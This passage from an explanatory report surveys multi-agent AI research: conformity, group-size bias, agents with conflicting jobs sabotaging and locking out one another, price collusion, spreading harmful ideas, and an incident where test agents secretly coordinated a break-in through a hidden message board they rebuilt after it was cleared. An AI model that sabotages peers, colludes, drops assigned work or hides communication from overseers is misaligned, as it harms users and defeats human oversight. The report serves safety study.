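A team can also go wrong because its members copy one another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this in groups of 50 agents with no memory or leader. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from cats versus dogs to renewable energy versus fossil fuels. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose which of the two opinions to support.

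Let *m* be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. In nearly every case, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures its own preference for the first opinion.

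With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time, so the group will usually drift towards it. But if only 2 of the 50 agents support the first opinion at the start, *m* is −0.92 and an agent chooses that opinion only about 4% of the time. Since 4% of 50 is 2, the group stays roughly where it is, even though every agent slightly prefers the first opinion.

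With β still at 2, the group can't get stuck if the preference is strong enough that an agent in an evenly divided group would choose the preferred opinion more than about 74% of the time. If β is 1 or less, the group can't get stuck, however weak the preference is.

According to the formula, groups running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. The researchers tested 20 pairs for each model by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model didn't prefer, and the formula predicted well which groups would stay there. One exception for Gemma was renewable energy, which its groups always came to support, however many agents started on the side of fossil fuels.

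De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it is stuck on the opinion its members don't prefer. The term doesn't imply that the opinion is unethical; it could be a preference for dogs. The agents also had no information except a list of other agents' choices, and their answers had no consequences. An agent with its own evidence might well conform less.

Following others can also correct an agent's mistakes. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares cases where agents switched to a better majority answer with cases where they switched to a worse one. In groups of language models, even one switch could decide whether the discussion helped or hurt. A developer who made agents less willing to follow the majority would therefore also lose some corrections.

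### How large a group to test

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that even testing a group of agents may not be enough if the group is the wrong size. In the game it used, two agents at a time each choose one of two words, such as "short" and "tall". Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds, and nobody tells the group to agree on a word.

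The researchers used four models and 11 pairs of words. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible set of remembered rounds, then used those probabilities to simulate groups. This let them study much larger groups than would have been practical to run directly.

Almost every group eventually agreed on one word, but often not the one that single agents preferred. When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents had nearly the same tendencies across all four models, but groups of 24 settled on "her" with two of the models and "his" with the other two. A single agent running on Meta's Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

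In small groups, chance has a large effect because a word that happens to come up early is stored in several agents' memories. Beyond a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. This threshold ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with a few dozen agents could therefore miss a bias that would be certain to appear in a much larger group.

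Large groups were more predictable than small ones, which helps an overseer, but nobody could have predicted the outcome just by asking each agent what it preferred. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a bias that arises in the group, which they distinguish from acting against human values. Neither they nor De Marzo's group tested whether an orchestrator would change the result.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

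In those experiments, agents had no reason to fight one another. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model a reason to fight by assigning them incompatible jobs. Each had to rewrite a program on a shared machine in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others were there. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

With every model, the agents quickly began to treat interference from the others as deliberate and to sabotage them. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. More capable models were not always less aggressive, since agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace.

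Some truces would also worry an overseer. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to find the best-performing language, and the losers gave up the jobs their users had assigned. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. Other groups referred the decision to a person entitled to make it.

Unlike the three judges, these agents behaved badly as individuals, but only because they interacted with other agents. Testing one agent alone on the same job would have revealed nothing wrong.

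Rivalry between agents isn't a reliable safeguard either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. They had agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could send private messages, and still matched one another's prices by watching a public list when they couldn't.

Agents can also harm one another without fighting or colluding. Anthropic had a group of agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, so they all sent requests as fast as possible to get their jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. They needed either somebody to ration the capacity or a rule that they all accepted. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on such rules, but didn't test whether an orchestrator would do better.

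### How easily bad ideas spread

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which defines a mind virus as an idea that leads agents to pass it on once they adopt it. In one set of tests, six agents worked on a coding project for 30 turns each. One had instructions to promote either a harmless idea, such as a love of whales, or a harmful one, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. An agent counted as converted if its notes to itself clearly argued for the idea.

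Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Even the Gemini agents rarely took seriously harmful actions, although those that adopted the belief often discussed isolating or removing members that had not. Excluding objectors from Shen's consulting teams was a milder version of the same behaviour.

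The researchers also passed ideas along chains of agents that met in pairs and then forgot the conversation, keeping only their files. Some ideas survived ten steps, but many changed on the way. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into advice about the computer system the agents were running on.

A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the danger is real but currently limited. Their results seem to conflict with the claim by De Marzo's group that more advanced models follow the majority more closely. Both could be right, because a model might readily copy others on a low-stakes question but still reject a harmful goal proposed in a message.

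How well a warning protects a large network depends on how many others each agent meets. If an idea has probability *p* of converting an agent at each meeting, it tends to keep spreading when converted agents meet more than 1/*p* others. With *p* at 20%, that is more than 5 agents. Suppose a warning cuts *p* to 1%. The idea would then die out in a team of six, but could still spread in a network where each agent meets several hundred others. (These probabilities are invented, and a warning might work better than this.)

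The warning also told agents roughly what to look out for. The researchers had to search for messages that would spread, and real groups might produce ideas that are harder to recognise. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that prevention may have been easy in these tests partly because naturally arising ideas are difficult to simulate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the agents were supposed to work independently, but they set up a hidden message board and coordinated the attack.

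The agents influenced one another's reasoning to some extent. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes one that decided to continue partly because its peers were doing the same. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) adds that an early agent misunderstood how the test would be scored, and that later agents accepted its interpretation. OpenAI once cleared the agents' message board without realising what it was, but this was not enough to stop them from coordinating, because they eventually set it up again.

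It is much harder to say whether coordination made the agents behave worse. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. If only such agents joined, many might have taken part in an attack even without encouragement. This could also explain why there is no public evidence that any agent reported the attack or tried to stop it.

OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and was using models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests, so the incident provides little evidence about how well monitors would control such a group. The test also had no comparison group of agents that were truly isolated. The incident does show that agents can form a network that nobody designed, so overseers can't assume that agents communicate only in the ways intended.

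### Orchestrators and peers

Most of this evidence concerns peers, and hardly any of it compares them with agents under an orchestrator:

| Evidence | How the agents were arranged | Comparison of central and peer control |
|---|---|---|
| Programming teams | A project manager assigned the work | None |
| Consulting teams | Several structures, always with one agent writing the proposal | Yes, with small differences |
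| Conformity and word games | Peers | None |
| Conflicting instructions | Peers | None |
| Spread of ideas | Peers, sometimes with a go-between | Only of who could reach whom |
| Hugging Face incident | Peers that were supposed to be isolated | None |

The comparison among consulting teams comes from 90 randomly chosen organisations of 3 to 16 agents, which were hierarchies, teams with a central hub, flat teams or randomly connected networks. Hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both the business and the ethics scores. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a clearer effect. However, even the flat teams relied on one communications director to write the proposal, so the study compares ways of passing information to one author more than it compares centralised and decentralised teams.

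In the tests of mind viruses, fewer agents adopted the idea when the first converted agent could message only one other agent, which could then reach the rest. An orchestrator occupies a similar position between its sub-agents, so central control might help block a harmful idea, but an orchestrator that adopted the idea could pass it to all of them. The drop in adoption may be exaggerated, because the researchers had developed the messages in a network where the first agent could reach every other agent.

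An orchestrator also has to judge whether its sub-agents' reports are true. In an experiment by Anthropic, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent received no warning, but it could detect the lies because the reports overlapped. When the source lied most often, Sonnet models chose the right route about 62% of the time, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An orchestrator running on a weaker model could therefore give bad instructions even if it is well intentioned. Real sub-agents that lie might be harder to catch than a script that lies at a fixed rate.

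Training sub-agents to follow instructions from a centre may make them more likely to follow bad suggestions from their peers. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason why they deferred to other agents in the Hugging Face incident. Researchers could test for this effect by training two otherwise identical groups of agents, only one of them to work under an orchestrator, and then giving both groups bad suggestions from their peers.
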